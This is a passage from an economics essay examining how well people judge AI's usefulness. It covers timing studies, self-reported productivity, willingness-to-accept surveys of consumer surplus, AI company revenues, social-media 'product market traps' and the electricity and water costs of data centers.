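People misjudge AI's speed on much simpler work too. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 600 people to predict how long 24 short tasks would take. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, summarising an article and writing a thank-you note. The researchers also timed about 1,000 people doing the tasks, some alone and some with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

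| Average seconds per task | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Measured | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |

People predicted their own speed well but thought AI would be twice as fast as it was. Writing the request took 49 seconds on average, and reading the reply took another 38. Using AI made people ten seconds slower on the easier version of each task. The overall time saving was small enough to be due to chance.

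People in the AI group had to use AI even to add two numbers, so these figures don't show how much time it saves someone who chooses when to use it. But Yu and colleagues let a separate group choose. That group used AI on 47 percent of the tasks, and those who used it saved no significant amount of time.

In Hawaii, 79 doctors and other clinicians spent three months with an AI scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the medical notes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) compares what the clinicians reported with logs from the records system. Before the trial, 32 percent said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards 8 percent did. According to the logs, the heavier users of the scribe saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes. Outside working hours they saved less than four minutes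 a day, which could be due to chance.

The comparison is imperfect because the survey covered all 79 clinicians, while the logs covered only the 45 heavier users. Harvey and colleagues also had no randomly chosen group without the scribe. But lighter users presumably saved even less time, so including them in the logs would probably widen the gap.

Time may also be the wrong measure. The clinicians' rating of how rushed they felt fell from 14.6 to 6.1 on a 20-point scale. A doctor who can look at her patient instead of typing benefits even if she goes home at the same hour. Researchers can't use logs to show that she is wrong about feeling less rushed.

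### People who underrated AI

At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, people with AI did better work but were less confident in it. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 professionals to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Among people working alone, those with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average proposal written with AI was better than about 64 percent of those written without it. Yet people with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10 percent.

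The question was about rank, not about how much AI had helped. Someone who assumes her colleagues also have AI could improve and still expect the same rank. That would explain why confidence didn't rise, but not why it fell. Many participants had submitted text written mostly by AI, and may have found it hard to judge work that wasn't entirely their own. People with AI also seem to have been worse at picking their best ideas.

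People can also expect too little from AI. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), 54 people predicted how a 15-minute chat with an AI companion would affect them, on a 100-point scale where lower scores mean feeling less lonely. On average, they predicted 44 and reported 34 afterwards. People who chatted with another person predicted their feelings fairly accurately. But people who watched YouTube videos also felt less lonely than they had predicted, so the mistake wasn't unique to AI.

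People can judge a tool correctly in one respect and wrongly in another. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with an AI helper finished a game holding 27 of 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for players without one, and they correctly rated their own performance higher. When they then played without the helper, they still felt more successful than the others but had no reliable advantage. Players' ratings of their success were only a limited guide to their actual scores. The correlation between the two was 0.41, so the ratings account for about 17 percent of the variation in scores (0.41 squared).

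### Seven hours a week

Most published claims about how useful AI is rely only on what people believe. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that they came from online panels, so the survey may include too many frequent AI users. Hall also quotes Codreanu as saying that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. If the seven hours don't already exclude checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking gains only about five.

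The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, and nobody timed them. The figure may be about right, but METR's developers got the same kind of estimate wrong. Saving an hour also does not necessarily produce an extra hour's worth of science, since 41 percent of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Other workers report saving much less time than scientists do. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), people who had used generative AI in the past week said it had cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported almost no change. The difference may be because scientists have more work that suits AI, or because the surveys prompted people to think about time differently.

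Surveying more people cancels out errors that vary from person to person, but not an error that most people make in the same direction. About 95 percent of respondents in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) thought that AI made them more productive, but they could share such an error.

Asking people how much faster they work with AI may also be the wrong way to measure its value. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but not need the chart very much. Seven people reported the largest gains, of tenfold or more. METR could look up the public work of two of them and is confident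 that both exaggerated. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

Forecasts are weaker evidence than reports of experience. Among scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics, 98 percent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026, *Science at the Frontier*). But just hearing that AI is involved can raise expectations. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better when told that AI was assisting them, but the assistance was fake and their performance did not improve.

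### Judging a tool before learning to use it

Non-users have even less evidence than users about how useful AI would be to them. Economists call a product an experience good if people can judge its quality only by using it, as with a restaurant meal. Chatbots are experience goods too, and their quality is harder to judge because it depends partly on the skill of the person asking.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. Those with the model did better on average, but the gains varied widely. Skill at getting good answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who would gain, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People without much of that skill gained little or even did worse.

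Someone who tries a chatbot for an evening may correctly judge that it didn't help, yet underestimate what it could do for them after a month's practice. Molly White's change of mind after she learned how to prompt is consistent with this. But the time spent learning has to be weighed against the benefit. If a retired bookkeeper would need 20 hours of practice to save five hours on letters, her lack of interest is sensible.

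### Impressions of old versions

A correct judgment can also become wrong later. In *They all use it*, Ball (2024) describes an engineer who had tried AI once, found its answer completely wrong and never used it for coding. The engineer could only remember "some website" when asked which tool it was.

People who give up on a tool stop collecting evidence about it. Suppose a chatbot gets half of all questions right, and 100 people each ask it one question. The 50 who get a wrong answer stop using it for good. Two years later, the chatbot gets 90 percent right. The 50 who stayed will have noticed the improvement. Of the 50 who left, 45 would now get a correct answer to the same kind of question, but they have no reason to ask one. Their opinion is out of date, even though it is based on real experience.

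It's hard to say how many non-users are in this position. Measurements also go out of date. Someone who cites METR's 19 percent slowdown as a fact about today's tools has better data than the engineer but is making the same mistake.

### What access does to people's judgment

If skeptics are wrong only because they lack experience, using AI should make their judgment more accurate. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences quotes a formerly skeptical senior scientist who has used AI extensively since seeing how fast it worked. But this change of mind doesn't prove that the scientist's new opinion is more accurate than the old one.

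Yu and colleagues tested this in a further experiment with 592 people. Most began with two tasks that they had to do either with AI or without it. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started without it. They also judged its speed less accurately. People who chose AI took about seven seconds longer, but those who had started with AI were less likely to agree that the easy tasks were quicker without it.

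Two short tasks give people far less experience with AI than a month of daily use, and Yu and colleagues didn't set out to recruit skeptics. People may also have kept using AI out of habit. At Procter & Gamble, where people spent a full day on the work, those who enjoyed using AI more also raised their expectations of using it in future. This is only a correlation, but it suggests people decide whether to keep using a tool partly by how pleasant it is, which may have little to do with how much it improves their work.

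Guidance may do more than access alone. When Anand and Idan gave participants conceptual maps of the subject, the differences in results shrank. A fair test of skepticism would give a random half of a group of skeptics access to AI and training, then measure everyone's work as well as their opinions.

Until someone runs that test, neither side can rely on the premise that people are good judges of what is useful to them. In the timing studies, people mostly overrated AI, so skeptics have good reason to discount reports of large time savings. But that doesn't make non-users' estimates any better, and the Procter & Gamble results show that people can do better work with AI without realising it. There is no standard correction, such as halving whatever enthusiasts report, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the task, the tool and whether the question is about speed,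 quality or how the work feels.

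## What do users pay, and what would they need to be paid to give AI up?

Economists estimate a product's private value in money, which ratings of usefulness don't do, by looking at what people pay for it or asking how much they would need to be paid to give it up. Both measures rely on users' own judgments. A programmer who wrongly believes that AI speeds her up will pay too much for it and want too much money to give it up.

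### Who pays, and how much

*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying ChatGPT subscribers on 2 December 2026. That is about one in 12 of its 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI had announced more than 50 million in February, but that figure covered only consumer plans, while the new one also includes business plans. OpenAI hasn't published the split, so the number of people paying for their own subscriptions may not have doubled.

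OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's was $16.96 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable. Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that if a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue this autumn was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by one closer to Anthropic's.

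Revenue understates what AI is worth to its users, mainly because most of them pay nothing. A free user who would have paid $30 a month gets $30 of value each month but adds nothing to subscription revenue. OpenAI does earn some money from free users through ads, which it began showing in February. In August, its advertising business was on track for $1 billion a year (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), which is less than a dollar per weekly user. Revenue also leaves out the consumer surplus of people who do pay.

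But revenue can also make AI look more valuable to users than it is, because the buyer and the user are often different people. Consumers provided about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but by August businesses were providing more than half, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). Suppose a translation agency pays $1,000 a month for 50 subscriptions and only ten of its translators ever log in. The $1,000 reflects what the manager expected the subscriptions to be worth to the agency, not how many people find AI useful. Zitron made a similar objection about the half a million accounts that came from one deal with a university.

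Companies may also sell AI for less than it costs to provide. Suppose a subscription costs $30 a month to run, sells for $20 and is worth $25 to the buyer. The buyer gains $5 a month and the seller loses $10, so the sale adds $20 to monthly revenue but leaves buyer and seller together $5 worse off.

It is hard to tell how common such sales are. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. That spending also covers research and free users, so an ordinary paid subscription could still be profitable. Anthropic's costs have fallen much faster relative to its sales. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 251 percent of revenue in early 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million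 that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the next.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recent momentum partly to "aggressive price cuts." Customers who bought only after a cut presumably value the product at more than the new price but less than the old one. So revenue can rise without AI becoming more valuable to each customer.

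### One offer per person

Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they already have. It works for free products because people can say what they would want in return for losing a chatbot even if they never paid for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI.

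In March 2026, researchers surveyed 1,908 AI users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked each person whether they would give up AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. A computer picked the amount at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Each person got a single offer, so roughly 270 people considered each amount.

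One answer reveals very little about a person's valuation, since someone who turns down $20 might want $25 or $5,000. But because the amounts were random, people offered $20 should resemble those offered $200, so comparing the share of each group that accepted shows how valuations vary across users.

The payment people would accept to give up AI should equal their consumer surplus, not their full private value. A subscriber who values ChatGPT at $60 a month and pays $20 for it should accept anything over $40, because she would also save the $20. Nguyen makes this argument in *What is generative AI worth?*, Stanford University's online tracker of these estimates, but it doesn't quite fit everyone. An employee whose firm pays for the subscription saves nothing by giving it up, and neither does someone whose subscription renewed yesterday.

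### From answers to a total

To turn the answers into a curve, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a logit model, a standard formula for the probability of a yes. The probability that a user accepts an offer of $p$ dollars is

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \Lambda(\alpha + \beta \ln p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \ln p)}}$$

Here Λ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. α sets how readily people accept in general, and β sets how much more readily they accept as the offer grows. Because of the logarithm, raising the offer from $10 to $20 has the same effect in the formula as raising it from $100 to $200.

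The median is the offer that half of users would accept. The probability is one half when the expression in brackets is zero, so

$$\text{median} = e^{-\alpha/\beta}$$

which came to about $11 a month.

The mean is the area under the curve that shows what share of users would *refuse* each amount:

$$\text{mean} = \int_0^{500} \left[1 - \Lambda(\alpha + \beta \ln p)\right] dp$$

A user who needs exactly $40 refuses every offer below that amount and accepts every offer above it, so she adds one unit to the area under the curve for each of the first 40 dollars. Dividing the total area by the number of users therefore gives the average valuation. Calculated up to $500, the highest offer, the average was $124.50 a month.

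Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't publish α and β for this curve, but only one pair of values, about −1.0 and 0.41, produces both their median and their mean. Those values imply the following:

| Offer for one month without AI | Users who would refuse it |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

The final step is to multiply the mean by the number of users and by 12 months. Using the adoption rate of 56 percent that Bick, Blandin and Deming found among Americans aged 18 to 64, there were 115.3 million users:

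$$124.50 \times 115.3\ \text{million} \times 12 \approx 172\ \text{billion dollars a year}$$

In July 2025, the same method had given a mean valuation of $98 and 98.8 million users, for a total of $116 billion. About $31 billion of the $56 billion increase came from higher valuations and about $19 billion from new users. The other $5 billion or so came from the combination of the two, because the higher average valuation also applied to the new users.

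Nguyen reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The average valuation fell slightly after March, so all of the growth after that came from new users. If the tracker used the 61.8 percent adoption rate that Bick and his colleagues found that spring, the average valuation was about $120. The average could have fallen slightly even if no existing user became less keen, because people who start using a chatbot in its fourth year are probably less enthusiastic than those who started in its first.

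### Twelve percent of users, half the value

Suppose five neighbours who use a chatbot would need to be paid $0, $2, $10, $110 and $500 to give it up for a month. The mean is $124.40 and the median is $10, which are close to the real mean and median. The mean is useful for estimating the chatbot's total value to all users, and the median for describing what a typical user would need to be paid.

If the chatbot disappeared, the five neighbours would together lose $622 worth of service. Multiplying the mean, about $124, by five gives that total, while multiplying the median, $10, by five gives only $50. That is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the mean for their total. The median better describes the typical user, because two of the neighbours value the chatbot at $110 or more and the other three would give it up for $10 or less.

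The median user values generative AI at about $137 a year. The typical American values it at even less, because 44 percent of adults under 65 don't use it at all. On the curve above, 27 percent of users, or 15 percent of adults under 65, would give it up for a month for $1. If non-users would also accept $1, a month of AI is worth no more than that to 59 percent of adults under 65. A blog post by stevenc81 therefore overstates the value when it infers from the $124.50 monthly mean that "the typical American" values generative AI at about $1,500 a year.

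A small group of users accounts for much of the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12 percent refused even $500. Since the calculation counts each of them at $500, they contribute

$$0.12 \times 500 = 60$$

dollars to the $124.50 mean, or nearly half. The less enthusiastic half of users all have valuations below about $11.50, so together they can contribute at most $5.75, which is less than 5 percent. In the national total, some 58 million people account for less than $8 billion a year, and about 14 million people account for $83 billion.

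How often people use AI predicts their valuation better than anything else in the survey. Regular users had a median valuation $36.90 higher than infrequent users, after adjusting for other differences. Using AI for work added $9.10. Older users valued it more than younger ones, although older people are much less likely to use it. A college degree made no clear difference, and having a paid subscription added only $2.90. The subscription difference may be small partly because subscribers who pay for themselves would save the fee by giving AI up.

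So a skeptic who finds chatbots mildly handy and wouldn't miss them is a fairly ordinary user. But her experience is a poor guide to AI's total value, because most of that value goes to people unlike her. An enthusiast who would refuse $500 to give up AI is right about how much it is worth to him, but wrong if he thinks most users feel the same.

### Figures that don't match

The paper's median for July 2025 is $3.39 in the table (rounded to $3.40 in the abstract) but $2.27 in two places in the text. The text also puts the median's rise at "roughly a factor of five", which is right if it started at $2.27, but from $3.39 the rise is a little more than threefold. The discrepancy doesn't affect the total, which is calculated from the mean. With either figure, the typical user valued a month of AI at about the price of one coffee in 2025 and about three in 2026.

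A more important mismatch is that 12 percent of the people offered $500 refused it, while the curve with a mean of $124.50 implies that nearly 18 percent would. A curve of the same shape and median, but with 12 percent refusing $500, would have a mean of only about $100, and the total would be $138 billion instead of $172 billion. The group had about 270 people, so chance alone could move the 12 percent by four points either way, and the curve may be closer to the truth than the group's answers are. Still, the total could be about a quarter too high because the formula doesn't fit the people who value AI most very well.

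The growth since 2024 is also uncertain. Collis, one of the paper's five economists, presented slides that put the 2024 total at $97 billion, based on 82.3 million users and an average of $98 a month. The paper gives the same $98 average for July 2025. The average may have stayed the same, or one set of answers may have been used for both years, in which case the growth from $97 billion to $116 billion is just growth in the number of users. The medians do suggest that valuations have risen, since a survey of 502 people in December 2024 found a median of only 52 cents.

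### Comparing surplus with revenue

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson contrast the $97 billion with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States in 2024. In his slides, Collis concludes that about 93 percent of the welfare gains went to consumers, which is $97 billion divided by the $104 billion total. But the $7 billion is revenue, and a company gains only what is left after costs, which is nothing if it loses money.

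Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate for 2025 with worldwide revenue of $14.2 billion, which the consultancy Gartner forecast in July of that year. AI companies now earn far more, with OpenAI and Anthropic together taking in about $27 billion in one quarter of 2026. But much of that came from businesses, and consumer surplus should be compared with what consumers spend. Consumers now provide less than half of OpenAI's revenue, so at its third-quarter rate they pay it less than $20 billion a year worldwide. Even if the $183 billion estimate is several times too high, American users seem to get more out of AI than they pay for it.

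### How far to trust the answers

The offers were hypothetical, so no one actually had to choose between $500 and a month of ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the results and propose testing real choices next. They argue that the bias was probably similar in each survey, so the estimated growth in value is more reliable than the estimated level. That's reasonable as long as people's feelings about AI companies didn't change much between surveys, because when no money is involved, someone can refuse an offer to show loyalty or accept one to show contempt.

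People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. A user who wants $100 to go without AI for a month might drop it if the price rose from nothing to $50. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured willingness to accept, the amount people would need to be paid to give AI up, because their respondents already had access. This is standard practice in economics. But a critic who asks whether people would pay for AI if they had to is asking about willingness to pay, which is probably lower.

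A few odd answers can have a large effect on the mean. Suppose that 5 percent of users refuse every offer, however little they value AI, because they dislike the idea of being bought. They would raise the mean by up to $25 and the annual total by nearly $35 billion. The survey included a check for careless answers, and 99.7 percent of people passed it, so inattention is unlikely to be a big problem. But the check wouldn't catch people who read the question carefully and refused on principle.

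The $500 limit affects the result even more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call it conservative, since some of the people who refused $500 might have wanted much more. But the curve falls so slowly that there is no natural place to stop. With β below 1, as it is here, the mean keeps growing for as long as the limit does:

| Highest valuation counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
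| $200 | about $65 | about $90 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $202 | about $280 billion |

The survey has no data on how anyone would respond to an offer of $1,000, so the last row only extends the formula. The first row discards real answers. Even so, the table shows that the $172 billion figure depends partly on where the economists set the limit. The median would be about $11 in all three cases, which makes it the more robust of the two figures.

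The online sample could make the estimate too high or too low. People who take surveys on Prolific may use AI more than the average user, and 56 percent of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree. But people who answer surveys for small payments may also be unusually willing to give things up for little money. The adoption rate comes from another survey, so the large number of AI users on Prolific doesn't inflate the number of users in the total.

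That number leaves out everyone aged 65 and over, so it is too low in that respect. Pew found that 23 percent of them use chatbots, or about 14 million people. If these older users value AI as much as younger users do, they would add about $21 billion a year.

### Other chatbots, other months and work

All AI tools together are worth much more to users than any one of them. A ChatGPT user who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini, so she might give up ChatGPT for a few dollars even if she would want hundreds to go without AI altogether. The ease of switching also helps explain why prices are low compared with what heavy users say AI is worth to them, since a company that charged close to that much would lose them to a rival.

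The wording of the question is ambiguous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe an offer to give up "all AI tools" in the body of the paper, but they wrote "any AI tool" in the questionnaire. Most people probably understood that they would lose every tool. Anyone who thought they could give up one and keep the rest would have accepted too little money, making the estimate too low. It is also unclear whether the offer covered AI summaries in search results. People may have assumed they would keep those, or not thought about them at all.

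Multiplying one month's value by 12 to estimate a year's value is also a guess. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people might want more than 12 times as much to give up AI for a year, because they can put off difficult tasks for a month. But a year also gives people time to get used to doing without AI, find another way to do the work, or discover that AI wasn't much help, which could lower the amount they'd want.

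In the sample, 48.6 percent used AI for their jobs, and their answers may include benefits that go to someone else. A consultant might refuse $500 to give up AI because she would fall behind her colleagues and risk her job. If AI lets her write twice as many reports for the same salary, most of the gain goes to her firm, which may already be paying for the subscription. Adding her $500 to the firm's extra profit would count some of the same reports twice. Part of what she fears losing also depends on her colleagues keeping their AI. If everyone at the firm gave it up together, nobody would fall behind, so the payments they would want individually could add up to more than they would lose as a group.

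Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses roll out AI, as The Decoder points out. His stake is a reason to want economists without one to repeat the survey, preferably with real money. It doesn't make the estimate wrong, and the paper lists most of its own weaknesses.

The estimate's largest omission, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, is that it leaves out producers' surplus and externalities (effects on other people), so it is not a full measure of welfare. OpenAI's adjusted losses alone were running at nearly $44 billion a year in the third quarter, though some of that money pays for research that may be useful later. The estimate also leaves out other effects, including digital addiction, the loss or gain of expertise, and changes in the pace of scientific discovery. Addiction is hard to account for with this method because a person who can't stop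 talking to a companion chatbot might refuse $500 to give it up and still be better off without it.

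## Who gains and who loses from AI without using it?

People can gain or lose from AI without ever opening a chatbot, so users' satisfaction can't settle whether AI is good for society.

Suppose an inland village and a coastal village have 100 residents each. In the inland village, 40 people use an AI tool and each gains $12 a month from it. The generator that powers the tool gives off fumes that do $6 of harm to every resident, including the users. In the coastal village, only five people, all fishermen, use an AI tool. It predicts storms and is worth $20 a month to each of them. The fishermen pass on its warnings, which are worth $3 to each of the 100 residents.

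| | Inland village | Coastal village |
|---|---|---|
| Users' gains | 40 × $12 = $480 | 5 × $20 = $100 |
| Effect on all residents | 100 × −$6 = −$600 | 100 × $3 = $300 |
| Total | −$120 | +$400 |

Every user in the inland village is $6 better off on balance and would truthfully tell a pollster that the tool is useful. The inland village has eight times as many AI users as the coastal village, but AI leaves the inland village as a whole worse off.

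Some people can lose even when the total is positive. If a filter on the generator cut the harm to $4 each, the inland village would be $80 better off overall, but the 60 non-users would still lose $4 each. The users could cover these losses exactly by paying $6 each into a fund, and each user would still be $2 ahead. Unless someone makes the users pay, the non-users bear the loss.

### Products that users wish didn't exist

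The harm can also be large enough to leave the users themselves worse off. If the fumes did $13 of harm to each resident, every user would be $1 worse off than if nobody had the tool. But a user who gave it up alone would lose $12 and reduce the harm to herself by only about 33 cents, so she would keep using it.

Economists have found something similar with social media in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). A product market trap is a product that people feel pressured to use because others use it, even though they would prefer it didn't exist.

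The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while their peers carried on as usual. They told the students that they would later pick an amount at random and offer it only to those who had asked for that much or less. A student who would quit for $40 but asked for $70 could miss out on an offer of $55, so students had a reason to answer honestly. They then repeated the question, but said that the other participants at the university would also be asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at their university to deactivate together.

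In this table, a positive amount is what students would need to be paid on average, and a negative amount is what they would pay:

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users, when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Users, when everyone quits | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users and non-users, when everyone quits | −$43 | −$9 |

TikTok users would pay $24 on average to be rid of the platform across their campus, and non-users would pay even more. Yet the same users would want an average of $55 to quit alone for a month, so asking only about quitting alone would make TikTok seem worth that much to them. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

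Only 5 percent of the students wanted a world without Maps, which has no social side, so they weren't simply hostile to apps. But their answers about TikTok aren't very consistent. Sixty percent of its users put a negative value on it when asked about money, while only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. College students may also feel more pressure to join in than older people do. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together, so they have an interest in the result.

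### Could chatbots be a trap?

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard measures of consumer surplus take other people's use as given. That applies to the $172 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated for generative AI, because they asked people only about giving it up by themselves. It isn't clear that anyone has yet asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up chatbots if everyone else on their campus did too.

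A trap could form in job applications. Suppose 100 equally good candidates apply for ten jobs, so each has a 10 percent chance. One candidate uses AI to polish her cover letter and raises her chance to 20 percent. Once everyone does the same, everyone's chance returns to 10 percent, and employers can learn less from the letters. A candidate who would rather write his own letter now needs AI to keep up. But this is a trap only if candidates lose more than they gain by no longer spending an evening on each letter.

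The same could happen with coursework if lecturers mark on a curve, because a student who refuses to use AI may get a lower grade than classmates who use it. If they all use it, their grades stay roughly the same and they may learn less. If a lecturer marks each essay on its own merits, students have much less reason to use AI just because their classmates do.

*Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) models a related problem, in which people share the benefit of a joint project, as students do in group work. Each of them may make less effort if they can use AI. The paper proves that the joint result can be much worse even when AI makes only a tiny difference to what each person contributes. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) models a slower process, in which each person gains from using AI but their combined use makes it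 worse. People publish what AI writes, companies train new models on it, and those models become less accurate and less varied.

Both papers are theoretical, so they show how a trap could arise but not that one has arisen. Much chatbot use also has little to do with the user's peers. Someone who gets help with a tax form benefits just as much if the neighbours never use AI, and would have no reason to pay for everyone to stop.

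### Electricity bills

People who live near data centers worry most about electricity costs. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 72 percent of people who opposed an AI data center in their community gave this as a reason.

Until recently, data centers may have made household electricity cheaper. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that their growth lowered the rates paid by the average American household by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. This happens because much of a grid's cost is fixed. If power lines cost $100 million a year and customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour covers 10 cents of that cost. If a data center uses another 250 million kilowatt-hours without needing new lines, the figure falls to 8 cents.

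Data center companies may choose states where electricity is likely to stay cheap, which would make data centers seem to lower prices. To avoid this bias, Watten and colleagues used the length of interstate highway that the government planned for each state in 1947. They argue that, after accounting for population and the size of the economy, these plans help predict where data centers go but don't otherwise affect electricity prices. That is open to doubt, because states with long highways tend to be large, and large states may have had smaller price rises for other reasons, such as more room for wind farms. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies help fund.

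More recent figures point the other way, at least in parts of the country. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in future. *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), written for an Illinois consumer group, reports that the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. According to Utility Dive (2026), PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions to data centers, including some not yet built.

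The monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), estimated that auction costs attributed to data centers made up $10.48 per megawatt-hour of the wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026. That is about $10 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, if its supplier passes on the full amount. The wholesale price rose by about $37 per megawatt-hour in a year, so these costs explain less than 30 percent of the rise, even if all of them were new. The $10.48 leaves out any effect of data centers on the price of electricity itself or on transmission charges. The monitor also notes that data centers didn't cause all of the increase in auction costs.

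Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what households in Texas would pay for electricity in 2030 if companies built all 371 data center projects announced there. Households would pay an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or $16.40 a month for 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices would add 1.12 cents of that, and charges for new power lines would add the rest. Depending on the weather, the total increase could range from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. Companies may never build some of these projects. With half of the announced demand, the wholesale part would fall to 0.71 cents.

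The past and future estimates can both be right. A new customer spreads fixed costs more widely when the grid has spare capacity, but drives up prices when power plants and lines are scarce. Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result. Even before any such limits, local effects may have differed from the average. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small rise in rates across some counties after their first data center arrived.

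Higher electricity bills hurt households, but not all of the extra money is lost to society. When scarcity pushes up the price of electricity, much of the increase goes to the owners of existing power plants. If the inland villagers had each lost $6 to higher electricity prices instead of fumes, and all $600 had become a power company's profit, the company's gain would have cancelled out their loss. Data centers also impose real costs on society through the fuel they use, the pollution they cause and the construction they require. But because higher bills include money that only changes hands, the $29.4 billion is better evidence of who is losing money than of how much AI costs the country as a whole.

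### Water and land

Water was the second most common reason in Quinnipiac's poll, at 64 percent. The writer Andy Masley argues that critics greatly overstate how much water and land data centers use. In *The AI water issue is fake* (2025), he estimates that all American data centers, including those unrelated to AI, accounted for about 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023, counting the water power plants used to generate their electricity.

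That is a good reply to the claim that chatbots are draining the country's water, but a national percentage is a poor measure of the effect on a particular town. A data center could take a tenth of the water from a small, dry town's only aquifer and barely change the national figure.

Land use is less of an external cost than it may seem, because a company has to pay a price that the landowner accepts. In the terms used for the leaf blower, that payment is part of the sellers' costs, $c$, while the noise that reaches the neighbours is part of $E$. Where the cost of water belongs depends on its price. If the company pays what the water is worth, including to the people who would otherwise have used it, the cost is in $c$. If the local utility charges less than that, other residents bear some of the cost, and their share is part of $E$.

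### Young workers

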